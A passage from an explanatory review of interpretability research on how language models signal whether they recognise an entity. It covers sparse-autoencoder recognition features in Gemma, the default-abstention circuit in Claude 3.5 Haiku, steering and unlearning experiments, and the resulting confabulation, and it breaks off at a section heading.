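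Training the models to reply "I don't know" gave the most extreme result. They stopped answering the questions but still completed the biographies with at least 98% accuracy, for both common and rare people. The models still encoded almost all of the facts, so their replies were a very poor guide to what they knew.

Krishnan and colleagues also tried to remove real facts from OLMo-7B, after counting how often each subject and answer appeared close together in its training corpus. Frequent facts were again harder to remove. Even when the model stopped producing a frequent answer, it still identified the answer as true when tested, and its score on this test never dropped below 99%.

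### Testing whether the knowledge is gone

These results suggest that unlearning often leaves a fact stored but keeps the model from retrieving it when asked a question. A useful first check is the encoding test that Calderon and colleagues used, in which a model continues the text that originally preceded the answer. If the model passes, the fact is still stored, but even if it fails, the fact could be reachable in some other way.

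For a model that has unlearned a person through recognition features, experimenters could artificially restore the "known" features while asking about that person. They could also ask the model whether it can answer, which neither unlearning study did. If the right answers returned, the training would have removed recognition and left the knowledge in place. If they did not, the best comparison would be a model trained without any text about the person, which is feasible with small models and invented biographies. Experimenters could then teach both models a few of the missing facts. If only the unlearned model began to recall other facts that nobody had retaught it, it would have retained those facts through the unlearning.

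## Internal features that mark an entity as known or unknown

The recognition features that Yamashita and colleagues used to make a model forget a person come from *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues studied three open models. They found that some features tend to be active for entities the model can recall facts about, and others for entities it cannot. By changing these features, they could make a model decline to answer a question about LeBron James or invent a birthday for a basketball player who does not exist.

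### How a model recalls a fact

A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its internal activity, which successive layers update. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and small networks called MLPs process each token separately. In the prompt "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", early attention heads combine information from the film's name at its last token, "Men", and early MLPs add attributes of the film to the activity there. Later attention heads then copy the relevant attribute to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the director's name.

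Ferrando and colleagues confirmed the main steps of this pathway in Google's open models Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They ran each model on a prompt about a known entity and on another about an unknown one. They then copied activity from the first run into the second, one place at a time, to see which copies restored the first answer. In the smaller model, two late attention heads mattered for all types of entity. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one head promoted words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and the other promoted "NBA" and "basketball".

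### Finding features with a sparse autoencoder

The individual numbers in a token's activity are hard to interpret, because each helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts this activity into a much longer list of features, nearly all of which are zero for any one token, and then tries to rebuild the original from them. Its training minimises

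(size of the rebuilding error)² + *λ* × (number of active features)

where *λ* sets how heavily extra features count against it. Each feature has a strength and a direction, and the rebuilt activity is the sum of the directions multiplied by their strengths, plus a constant. Nobody tells the autoencoder which features to find. In early work on images, as *Position* (2025) recounts, they included edges. In a language model, researchers usually work out what a feature stands for by reading the text that activates it.

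The directions also allow researchers to steer a model by changing a token's activity while the model runs:

new activity = old activity + *α* × feature's direction

A positive *α* strengthens the feature more as it increases. A change in the model's answers shows that the direction can affect them, though almost any direction might do so if *α* is high enough.

### The search for recognition features

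Ferrando and colleagues collected nearly 35,000 entities from Wikidata and had the models complete sentences about their attributes.

| Type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, year, genre |

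They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two attributes right and "unknown" if it got none right, and discarded those with exactly one. They then recorded which features were active at the last token of each name, using a public set of autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2. For each feature, they calculated a separation score:

separation score = share of known entities that activate the feature − share of unknown entities that activate it

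For example, a feature active on 80% of known players and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 as a sign of a known player. The search for features that mark unknown entities reversed the subtraction.

A feature might separate famous players from obscure ones but be useless for songs. To find general features, the researchers took each feature's lowest score across the four entity types and chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens, to select features specific to entities.

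In Gemma 2 2B, the scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 of 26 and then levelled off. The most general features also appeared in the middle layers. The two features the researchers chose are in layers 13 and 15, according to *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), a later audit of whether the model relies on them. Ferrando and colleagues found similar patterns in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

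Some of the examples pair a real name with an invented one that differs by a single word or letter. The known-entity feature was active on *12 Angry Men* and the unknown-entity feature on "20 Angry Men". The same happened with the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" and the invented "Turquoise Submarine", and with Michael Jordan and "Michael Joordan". The familiarity of the separate words cannot easily explain these results, since "20 Angry Men", for example, shares "Angry" and "Men" with the real title. However, these few examples do not show how often the features make such fine distinctions.

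### Songs the models should never have seen

Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff. The table gives the share of titles that activated each feature.

| Feature | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Known-entity | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |

The differences are in the expected direction. This check comes closer than the others to measuring exposure, because it selects songs by release date rather than by what the model can recall. But the unknown-entity feature missed nearly half the songs in both Gemma models. In the smaller model, at least 41% of the titles activated neither feature, so an inactive unknown-entity feature is weak evidence that a model has seen a song.

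The researchers acknowledge that some of the titles may have appeared in the training data. A new song can share its title with an older song or a common phrase, which could explain some of the activity in the known-entity feature.

### Predictable words as an alternative explanation

The features might instead respond to how predictable a word is. After "Michael", the word "Jordan" is fairly easy to predict, while the last word of an obscure name usually is not. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on a large sample of web text by comparing the features' activity at each token with the probability the model gave it. They found correlations between 0.00 and 0.07 in all three models and concluded that predictability alone cannot explain the features.

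The correlation of 0.067 for the known-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B is only weak evidence that the feature doesn't track predictability. The feature is active on only 0.6% of tokens, and a feature so rarely active can hardly have a high correlation with anything that varies across all text. If it were simply on or off, a correlation of 0.067 would mean that the tokens that activate it are more predictable than the rest by almost nine-tenths of a standard deviation, which is a large difference. The same calculation gives about two-thirds of a standard deviation for Gemma 2 9B but less than a tenth for Llama. Predictability could therefore account for part of the signal in the Gemma models. A better test would compare known and unknown names whose last words are equally predictable.

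### Why "known" does not mean "often seen"

The labels record whether a model recalled facts about an entity. Ferrando and colleagues did not count how often each entity was mentioned in the training text. Entities that a model can recall facts about are usually more famous and mentioned more often, so a feature that separates known from unknown entities could reflect recall, fame or frequency of mention.

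An "unknown" entity may also be one that the model has seen many times. Calderon and colleagues found that leading models fail to recall many facts they have encoded. A small model that gets all three facts about a player wrong may likewise have stored some of them. An entity could also be labelled "known" partly because the model guessed a film's genre or a city's country. The standard varies by type too, since two right answers are two-thirds of a player's attributes but only a third of a film's. Ferrando and colleagues recognise that guessing and failed recall could cause labelling errors, but they needed only a reasonable separation between the groups. Yamashita and colleagues later used generated names such as "Jaime Vasquez" as their unknown entities, which makes "unknown" closer to "never seen", although real people may share such names.

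Removing the entities with exactly one right answer makes the groups easier to separate. A high score shows that a feature distinguishes entities at the two ends of the range, but not whether it becomes gradually more active as a model knows more. The popularity judgments that Mozafari and colleagues collected have the same limitation, since success at the extremes is little evidence of success in the middle.

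The features also distinguish entities rather than particular facts about them. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the relation comes after the name. A language model processes each token using only the text before it, so the activity at "Men" is identical whether the prompt goes on to ask for the director or the running time. When the name comes first like this, no feature measured at the end of the name can separate a fact the model can recall about the film from one it cannot. A question such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?" puts the relation first, so activity at the name could differ from one fact to another. However, the researchers did not choose their features for their ability to separate facts about the same entity.

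### Steering a model towards abstention or invention

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether the features affect abstention by putting 100 questions about unknown entities to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. They counted a reply as an abstention if it contained a stock phrase such as "I don't have access to real-time information". The unaltered model declined to answer some questions about each type of entity.

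Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline nearly all of the questions. It also declined to say where LeBron James was born, although it had answered correctly without steering. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced abstention only slightly. In one case, the model at first declined to say when a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown was born. With the known-entity feature strengthened, it described Brown as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

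The changes were very strong. The values of *α* ran from 400 to 550, which made the added activity about twice as large as all of the token's original activity. The researchers show what different strengths did to a question about the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player the model did not know:

| *α* | Start or substance of the reply |
|---|---|
| 0 | Born in Berlin, Germany |
| 100 | Born in Germany |
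| 200–300 | No access to real-time information |
| 400 | Could not find any information |
| 500 | "I believe you're asking about" a professional soccer player |
| 600 | Unable to give details |
| 700 | Asks for the correct spelling of the name |
| 800–1,000 | Stray characters, then a soccer player called Leo Barnhart |

For this question, a steering strength of *α* = 200 was enough to make the model abstain instead of confabulating. But at 500, which is within the range used in the main experiment, the model wrongly described Barnhorst as a soccer player.

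The researchers also steered at both the last token of the name and the tokens that mark the end of the user's message, just before the reply. Because they had chosen the features for their activity on names, steering at the end-of-message tokens may have added a signal where it would rarely occur. Some of the effect could come from directly influencing the start of the reply rather than from making the name seem unfamiliar.

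Removing a feature avoids the problem of adding too much activity. Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-entity feature's direction. The model then abstained much less often on unknown entities, which suggests that this direction normally contributes to abstention.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer more often and removing it made the model decline less often, but strengthening the known-entity feature did not reduce how often it declined. There is therefore better evidence that a familiarity signal can stop a model from answering than that it can make a model answer.

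The autoencoders were fitted to the base version of Gemma 2, before any chat training, yet the features they found changed how the chat version abstained. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training led the model to use an existing signal for abstention. This fits the finding by Kang and colleagues that a model abstains on unfamiliar questions only if its fine-tuning has linked unfamiliarity to abstention.

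### Effects on attention and on direct questions

The features also affect the recall pathway. The late attention heads that extract attributes attended more to the name when the model knew the entity. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention, even for known entities, while strengthening the known-entity feature increased it. For Gemma, these experiments used an *α* of 100, at most a quarter of the strength used to change abstention.

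Ferrando and colleagues compared each chosen feature with ten random ones, using 100 prompts, to check that the effect was specific to the chosen feature. The table gives the number of comparisons, out of ten, in which the chosen feature changed attention in the expected direction significantly more than the random one did.

| Model | Known-entity feature | Unknown-entity feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
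| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown-entity feature succeeded in nine comparisons, so the low count may come from the particular feature they chose.

If less attention to the name makes the model retrieve less about it, the unknown-entity feature could cause recall failures as well as signal them. A model might have stored a player's birthplace but fail to retrieve it because the feature was active. The researchers would then have labelled the player "unknown" partly because of the feature they were trying to find. They measured attention in this experiment but not how many correct answers the model lost, so the size of any such effect is unclear.

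They also asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a given entity, and compared its scores for "Yes" and "No". The unaltered model leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature moved its answers about known entities towards "No", and strengthening the known-entity feature moved its answers about unknown entities slightly further towards "Yes". The model's internal activity thus distinguished known from unknown entities better than its answers did.

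### A separate feature for uncertainty

A signal about a particular fact would have to appear after the model has processed the whole question. Ferrando and colleagues looked for one in the chat version of Gemma 2B, an earlier model, at one of the formatting tokens between the question and the model's reply. Among the questions the model answered, they searched for features whose average activity differed most between right and wrong answers, relative to the variation within each group. They again preferred features that worked for every type of entity. The results don't cover players because the model declined almost every question about them.

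The best feature, in layer 13 of 18, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary web text, it was most active on passages about missing information, such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation." It therefore seems to represent the general idea that something is unknown. The model may have learned this idea as much from text about accidents and unannounced release dates as from its own errors.

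This feature comes after the question, so it could distinguish facts about the same entity. The AUROC does not show that it does, because the questions cover both known and unknown entities, and a feature that only separated these two groups would also score above 0.5. Even with an AUROC of 0.732, more than a quarter of the pairs of right and wrong answers would be in the wrong order, and the model had answered all of these questions despite the signal.

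### A default of not answering in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced a more detailed mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They asked the model which sport Michael Batkin plays. Batkin is fictitious, and it replied that it could find no definitive record of him. When they gave it an unfinished sentence about Batkin with no chat formatting, it wrote that he plays pickleball.

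The researchers used a method from a companion paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues to trace how the model reached its replies. They trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, in place of the original's MLP neurons. They then mapped which features strengthened or suppressed which others. This map is a hypothesis about the real model, so they tested it by changing the features in Claude itself.

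For the question about Batkin, the map shows three steps:

1. **The chat format activates "can't answer" features.** These features are active when the assistant lacks information or questions the user's premise. Features that respond to almost any chat prompt activate them directly, so the model starts from a default of not answering.
2. **The name strengthens them.** The pieces of "Michael Batkin", together with a general feature for first names, activate "unknown name" features. These in turn strengthen the "can't answer" features.
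3. **The "can't answer" features win.** The word "sport" activates other features that push the model to name a sport, but the push towards an apology is stronger.

When the question is about Michael Jordan, further features overcome the default:

1. **The name activates features specific to Jordan.** These promote "basketball" and also activate groups of "known entity" and "known answer" features.
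2. **The known features suppress the default.** Along with the Jordan features, they suppress the "can't answer" features, and the "unknown name" features are also much less active.
3. **The model answers.** With little left to push towards an apology, the features for Jordan and for sports in general produce "Basketball".

No model could learn a separate feature for every name it has never seen, but a default of this kind lets it treat all names as unknown until something familiar suppresses that response. This would also help explain why the models Jung and Gonen tested responded to rare concepts much as they did to invented ones. A few mentions in training may leave too weak a trace to suppress the default.

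The mechanism also fits the suggestion that chat training repurposed an existing signal, since the "can't answer" features in Claude depend heavily on the chat format. The two studies reveal different parts of the process. Lindsey and colleagues kept Claude's attention patterns fixed while building their map, so it could not show features changing how much attention a name receives, as features in Gemma did.

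### Changing the circuit in both directions

Lindsey and colleagues then strengthened or suppressed each group of features in both prompts. In the table, a strength of +5 means five times the group's reference level of activity, and a negative strength pushes that activity below zero.

| Question about | Features changed | Strength | Most probable start of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | None | – | "I", starting an apology: 99.7% |
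| Batkin | Known answer | +5 | "Chess": 51% |
| Batkin | Can't answer | −10 | "Chess": 39% |
| Batkin | Unknown name | −20 | "Chess": 88% |
| Jordan | None | – | "Basketball": 99.9% |
| Jordan | Known answer | −20 | Leads to words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified": 91% |
| Jordan | Can't answer | +20 | "I", starting an apology: 54% |
| Jordan | Unknown name | +20 | "Basketball": 99% |

All three changes to the Batkin prompt made the model confabulate. Strengthening the known-answer features reduced the probability of an apology from 99.7% to 9%, although the model had gained no information about Batkin. A reader could not tell from the reply alone that the model had no basis for it.

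The changes were less effective in the Jordan prompt. Strengthening the "can't answer" features made an apology the most probable reply, but "Basketball" still had a probability of 34%. Suppressing the known-answer features produced words that suggest uncertainty, but also "Playoffs", which suggests only that the model had been disrupted.

Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make the model abstain about Jordan, and stronger steering made the model malfunction before it produced an apology. The signal apparently did not reach the "can't answer" features, which stayed at 8% of their reference level. The Jordan features may have kept suppressing them. In the Batkin prompt, suppressing the "unknown name" features cut the "can't answer" features to 7%. An unfamiliar name thus seems to help maintain the default of not answering when nothing opposes it, but the same signal could not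 restore that default for a very familiar person. In Gemma 2 2B, strengthening the unknown-entity feature was enough to stop an answer about LeBron James, though the steering there also covered the tokens just before the reply.

The changes had to be very large compared with the features' activity in the original prompts, which Lindsey and colleagues take as a sign that they have found only part of the mechanism. The "unknown name" label is also partly an inference, because those features are active on last names in general and the researchers named them for their role in the circuit. The method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

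### Recognising a person or knowing an answer

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says that suppressing the default allows Claude to answer a question "when it knows the answer". In the research paper, Lindsey and colleagues say more cautiously that the circuit can distinguish familiar entities from unfamiliar ones, but that its output may only be a plausible guess about what the model is likely to know.

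The comparison between Batkin and Jordan cannot settle whether the circuit follows entity exposure, fact exposure or recall, because the two questions differ in all three. Jordan is famous, texts about him constantly mention basketball, and the model can easily recall his sport, while none of this is true of Batkin. The name "known answer" suggests that those features follow recall, but Lindsey and colleagues describe them as active for questions about things the model is likely to know about, a description that would also fit features that follow fame.

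A more informative experiment would keep Jordan's name and ask for something little known about him. If the known-answer features track recall, they should be much weaker than for the question about his sport. One case from Lindsey and colleagues points towards familiarity instead. Some of the same features were active when Claude wrongly credited a paper to Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher.

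## Tests of what the familiarity signals represent

It remains open whether the features in Gemma and Claude reflect familiarity with a name or the ability to answer, and whether a model relies on them when nobody is steering it.

### Why steering does not prove ordinary use

Steering a feature can change a model's behavior even if the model doesn't normally rely on that feature. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, published in October 2026, Che and Li audited the known-entity and unknown-entity features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B. On 400 ordinary questions about unknown entities, the unknown-entity feature had a median value of 4.8 and never rose above 31.7. The published steering experiments raised it to about 118. A change that large may affect parts of the network that normal variation in the feature never reaches.

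Che and Li first confirmed the original findings. On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity feature separated known from unknown entities with an AUROC of 0.874, and the unknown-entity feature did so with an AUROC of 0.745. Steering with the unknown-entity feature raised abstention from 33% to 79%.

They then set the feature to a chosen value at the last token of the name only, using new questions about unknown entities:

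| Value of the unknown-entity feature | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Left alone | 37.0% |
| 15.5, high but natural | 38.5% |
| 118, the level that steering reaches | 49.0% |

The natural value made almost no difference (95% interval for the change, −1.2 to 4.2 percentage points). The extreme value added 12 points, compared with 46 for the published steering, which also changes the tokens between the name and the reply. So much of the steering effect probably comes from changing those later tokens.

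### Exchanging natural values

The main test used 148 pairs of questions of the same type, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. Gemma abstained on 30% of the known entities and 58% of the unknown ones, a gap of 28 points. Che and Li measured how much of this gap a feature could account for in two ways:

- **Installation** copies the feature's value from the unknown entity's prompt into the known entity's prompt. If the feature accounted for the whole gap, abstention on known entities would rise by 28 points, which counts as 1.
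- **Removal** copies the value the other way and measures how much abstention on unknown entities falls.

For some representations, they added a third test, rescue. They changed the model's activity in an earlier layer, which reduced abstention. They then restored the representation's natural value in a later layer and measured how much of the lost abstention returned.

| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
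|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Grammar features, Pythia | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The grammar features, which help a small model choose between verbs such as "is" and "are", were a control. Their high scores show that these tests can detect a representation that a model uses. In a second control, Che and Li moved a refusal-linked direction in Gemma to a natural value, and refusals rose by 29 points.

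Neither entity feature had an effect clearly different from zero. However, the intervals are wide, and the highest reaches 0.39, so a feature could still account for over a third of the gap. Neither feature alone is likely to account for most of it.

The known–unknown directions are the differences between a model's average activity for known and for unknown entities, so they can include information that a single feature misses. They also had larger effects. In Llama, installing the unknown value produced nearly the usual abstention, but removing it had little effect, perhaps because other parts of the network carry the same information. In Gemma, removing it had a large effect and installing it had a small one.

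Changing a single token in a single layer may also understate how much a model uses a signal. Removing the refusal direction at one place lowered refusals by about 5 points, but removing it from every layer and token lowered them by 45. This may explain why Ferrando and colleagues clearly reduced abstention when they stopped every layer from writing in the unknown-entity feature's direction. The audit therefore shows that these two features can strongly control abstention while explaining little of it at their natural values, but not that Gemma ignores familiarity.

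A further test measured recall. Gemma answers questions about the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* more accurately when they use its full name than when they call it "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs of common and rare names, the common name raised both accuracy, by 11.2 points, and the value of the known-entity feature. Copying all of the activity at the end of the common name into the rare name's prompt recovered nearly the whole gain in accuracy (10.6 points), but copying only the feature's value lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The model had the same stored facts in both cases, so the common name gave it better access to them through something other than this feature.

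Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found a similar split in the same model. A classifier perfectly separated 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", from 50 about real ones. But adding the direction that separated the two groups made Gemma fabricate more, and strengthening another feature for unrecognised names up to fifty times did not change how often it abstained. The size of the vector for the name's token, before any layer had processed it, was alone enough to sort 83% of the questions correctly, so some of the signal may reflect the rarity of the letters in an invented name.

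### Famous, obscure and invented Poles

A study of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, addresses both the spelling problem and the difference between recognising someone and knowing about them. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four models about 42 famous Polish athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. The prompt was "Who is…?" followed by an instruction to answer in one sentence.

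The study measures activation dispersion, which is how widely activity is spread across the neurons in a layer. Each neuron's share of the activity, *p*, is its squared activity divided by the sum of all the squares. Then

effective number of active neurons = 1 ÷ (sum of *p*²)

If four neurons are equally active and the rest are silent, each share is 1/4, the squares add up to 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, and the effective number is 4. If one neuron has all the activity, the effective number is 1. Brzezinka also used entropy, −(sum of *p* log *p*), which also rises as activity spreads out. The idea is that recalling something activates a small group of neurons, while an unfamiliar name leaves the activity more spread out. Brzezinka took both measurements at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

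The table gives the AUROC for separating each pair of groups, using the better measure and the best layer. The last column gives the number of famous athletes for whom a judge model marked all five sampled answers strictly correct.

| Model size | Famous vs invented | Famous vs obscure | Obscure vs invented | Strictly correct, out of 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.946 | 0.989 | 0.699 | 0 |
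| 4.5 billion | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.741 | 2 |
| 7 billion | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.824 | 10 |
| 11 billion | 0.972 | 0.971 | 0.806 | 19 |

Picking the best layer inflates these scores. When Brzezinka shuffled the labels and picked the best layer again, the scores averaged about 0.65, and 5% exceeded roughly 0.71. The score for separating famous from invented athletes is far above that, and it stayed at 0.93–0.97 when Brzezinka chose the layer using half of the names and tested it on the other half.

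### Recognition without reliable answers

The smallest model separated famous from invented athletes very well, but under the strict standard it did not answer reliably about any of them. That standard exaggerates the contrast because it also penalised answers cut off by the length limit. Under a more lenient standard, at least three of the five answers were acceptable for 19 of the 42 athletes.

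Even so, a signal that tracked success by this standard could not explain the result. If it perfectly separated those 19 athletes from the invented ones but could not distinguish the other 23 from invented names at all, its AUROC would be 19/42 + ½ × 23/42, or about 0.73, well below the 0.946 that Brzezinka found. The actual signal also poorly predicted which famous athletes a model would describe correctly.

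This suggests that the signal follows recognition rather than the ability to answer, but only when the answer has to meet a demanding standard. Under both standards, an answer was wrong if it added an important false achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. A model could fail even if it knew Lewandowski's sport, so the signal may still follow the ability to say roughly who someone is. The comparison also can't show whether recognition improves with model size, because even the smallest model scores close to the maximum.

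### How much of the signal is spelling

Famous and obscure athletes both have real names, so odd spelling in the invented names cannot explain why the models separated these two groups. But if dispersion measured only familiarity, it should hardly separate obscure athletes from invented ones, because the training data should contain almost nothing about either. The scores for that comparison were 0.70–0.82. Shuffled labels could produce a score as high as the lowest of these, but the two larger models scored clearly higher. Dispersion probably depends partly on how a name is spelled or how plausible it looks, though some of the obscure athletes' names may also have appeared a few times in the training data.

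Brzezinka treats these scores as an upper limit on the contribution of spelling. That may be too confident, because famous names can also look different from obscure ones. In the two smaller models, the number of tokens in a name alone separated famous from obscure athletes with an AUROC of 0.694. Tokenizers tend to split common strings into fewer tokens, so a name's token count is a crude sign of how common its parts are.

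A test of the same names on two versions of Google's Gemma 4, which does not specialise in Polish, gives better evidence against a pure spelling effect. Dispersion still separated famous from invented cities and writers well (0.92–1.00), but its scores for athletes and musicians fell to 0.66–0.87, even though the spellings were identical. Gemma had much less knowledge of the athletes, and its larger version met the strict standard for only 7 of the 42 famous ones. The models also differ in design and in how they split names into tokens, so familiarity may not account for the whole drop.

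The study also shows that a model can have a familiarity signal and still almost never decline or hedge. In 2,520 answers about athletes, the Bielik models declined twice and hedged once. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged abstention, but the larger Gemma 4 model, given the same prompt, declined all five times for 28 of the obscure athletes, 24 of the invented ones and 7 of the famous ones. The difference between the models may come from later training, as the experiments by Kang and colleagues would suggest.

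### Neurons tied to one entity

If recognition depended only on spelling, models should not recognise a misspelled name. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for single neurons that respond to one entity however a prompt refers to it. They gave seven models phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and ranked every neuron by how strongly and consistently it responded at the end of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top-ranked neuron was in the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the 200 entities tested.

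Most misspellings and rephrasings of Barack Obama's name led to the same neuron. Different forms of the FBI's name also shared a neuron, as did the name of Paris in several languages. These neurons therefore seem to respond to identity more than to particular spellings. But some different entities also share a neuron, such as "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid", "Troy" and "Helen of Troy", and "Japan" and "Empire of Japan". The researchers measured activity at the last token of each name, so some neurons may be responding to the final word.

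The researchers then tested whether the neurons affect recall. When they multiplied the Obama neuron's activity by −3, the model's recall about Obama fell to 12% of its normal level, while recall about Trump stayed above 99%. Across all entities, 131 of the 200 neurons passed a test of this kind.

They also replaced names with "X" in 109 questions that the model could answer, and gave X the average activity for an entity. Activating the correct entity's neuron put the right answer among the five most probable next tokens for 63% of the questions, compared with 2% for another entity's neuron. However, they chose the activation strength that worked best for each entity, which makes success more likely.

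These interventions have the same weakness as steering, because they may give a neuron values it never takes naturally. The effects were also much less consistent in most of the other models, and all 200 entities were popular. A name could look unknown to a model because the model has no such neuron for it, but testing that would require rare entities as well.

### Familiar fiction and invented claims

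Familiarity can also affect judgments about other facts. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) asked 21 open models whether true statements were true, false or neither, before and after adding 100 untrue statements to the prompt. Some of these came from well-known fiction, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others used invented words, such as one placing the city of "Norminsk" in "Jamoates".

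The invented statements disrupted the models' earlier judgments more than fiction did. For statements about cities, the median model withdrew just over half of its earlier "true" judgments after reading invented statements, compared with 27% after reading fiction. For word definitions, the figures were 49–67% for two kinds of invented statement and 34% for fiction. The difference was less clear for medical statements.

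This is evidence that unfamiliar material in a prompt changes what models accept, but it is weak evidence of how well they judge their own knowledge. The facts the models withdrew were the same in every condition, so exposure to those facts cannot explain the difference. A hundred meaningless statements might also make a model more likely to choose "neither". Dies and colleagues could not search the training data, so they assumed that famous fiction appeared in it and that their invented words did not.

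### Comparing the signals with counts of mentions

None of these studies counted how often the names appeared in a model's training text, so their results cannot show whether the familiarity signals track exposure or recall. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to measure a familiarity signal in a model whose training text they can search.

The closest attempt is by Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, who compared frequently mentioned entities with entities that appear exactly once in OLMo 2's pretraining text. They asked multiple-choice questions about both groups and trained classifiers on the model's internal activity to predict whether its answers were right. These are the results for the 32-billion-parameter model:

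| | Frequent entities | Entities mentioned once |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 92.2% | 68.2% |
| Correct judgments of its own answers | 92.3% | 67.0% |
| Score of a linear classifier | 72.3% | 84.3% |
| Score of a second classifier | 93.0% | 79.4% |

A model that called every answer correct would score 92.2% and 68.2%, almost exactly what this one did, so these scores are weak evidence for Ye and colleagues' conclusion that models judge their own answers reliably on material they have seen. Ye and colleagues also argue that models store rare facts they fail to express, because the linear classifier scored 84% for rare entities in the 7-billion-parameter model, which answered only 54% of those questions correctly. But these two numbers measure different things, since a classifier can detect that an answer is wrong even if the model doesn't store the right one. The two classifiers also differ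 in which group they score higher on.

The classifiers predict correctness, not familiarity. No published study seems to have compared the recognition features, or activation dispersion, with how often entities are mentioned in training data, from rare to common. Such a study would need to test for exposure and recall separately. A signal of exposure should rise with the number of mentions even among entities that the model can answer questions about equally well. If the number of mentions is held constant, a signal of recall should be stronger for the entities the model can answer questions about.

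Researchers could already watch a familiarity signal develop as mentions accumulate, using the models and labelled training text from Gottesman and colleagues. The text contains 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities, and the team saved its models every 1,000 training steps. The models are small and have had no chat training, so they are better suited to testing what a signal represents than whether it makes a model abstain.

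OLMo has larger models and chat versions, but its training text is much harder to search. Mozafari and colleagues needed 16 machines with 380 processor cores each to index it. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) follows four sizes of OLMo 2 through 26 checkpoints each to see when models rely on how frequently entities are mentioned to compare them, for example when comparing countries by area. Researchers could use the same checkpoints to test whether a familiarity signal appears before a model can recall the facts. In the chat versions, they could then swap the signal's natural values, as Che and Li did, between entities that are mentioned different numbers of times but whose facts the model recalls equally well.

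## Confabulation about familiar names

If a model's sense of knowing depends more on recognising a name than on knowing the fact in question, we would expect it to decline questions about people it doesn't recognise but invent answers about people it does. Lindsey and colleagues traced one such invented answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they had found declines to answer by default.

### A paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write

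The researchers asked the model to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, who is well known for work on deep learning. It named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by three other people. They then asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors. The model replied that it could not confidently name one.

In the Batson prompt, the "can't answer" features were active, and two features that seem to represent unknown names strengthened them. The known-answer features from the Michael Jordan prompt were all inactive. When the researchers activated them artificially, the model confabulated.

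In the Karpathy prompt, several known-answer and known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers suppressed the known-answer and known-entity features, the "can't answer" features grew stronger, and the model eventually declined to name a paper.

Lindsey and colleagues describe their cases as existence proofs. This case shows that features that respond to a familiar name can stop a model from abstaining when it does not have the right answer. It cannot show how often this happens, and the researchers had to make a large change to suppress the features, as they did in their other experiments.

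The case also does not show why the model failed to name a paper Karpathy wrote. The researchers do not report asking for one in other ways. The model may never have learned the titles of his papers, or it may have stored some and failed to recall them. His association with ImageNet may also have interfered, because he co-authored a different well-known paper with "ImageNet" in its title.

### Errors that depend on the name

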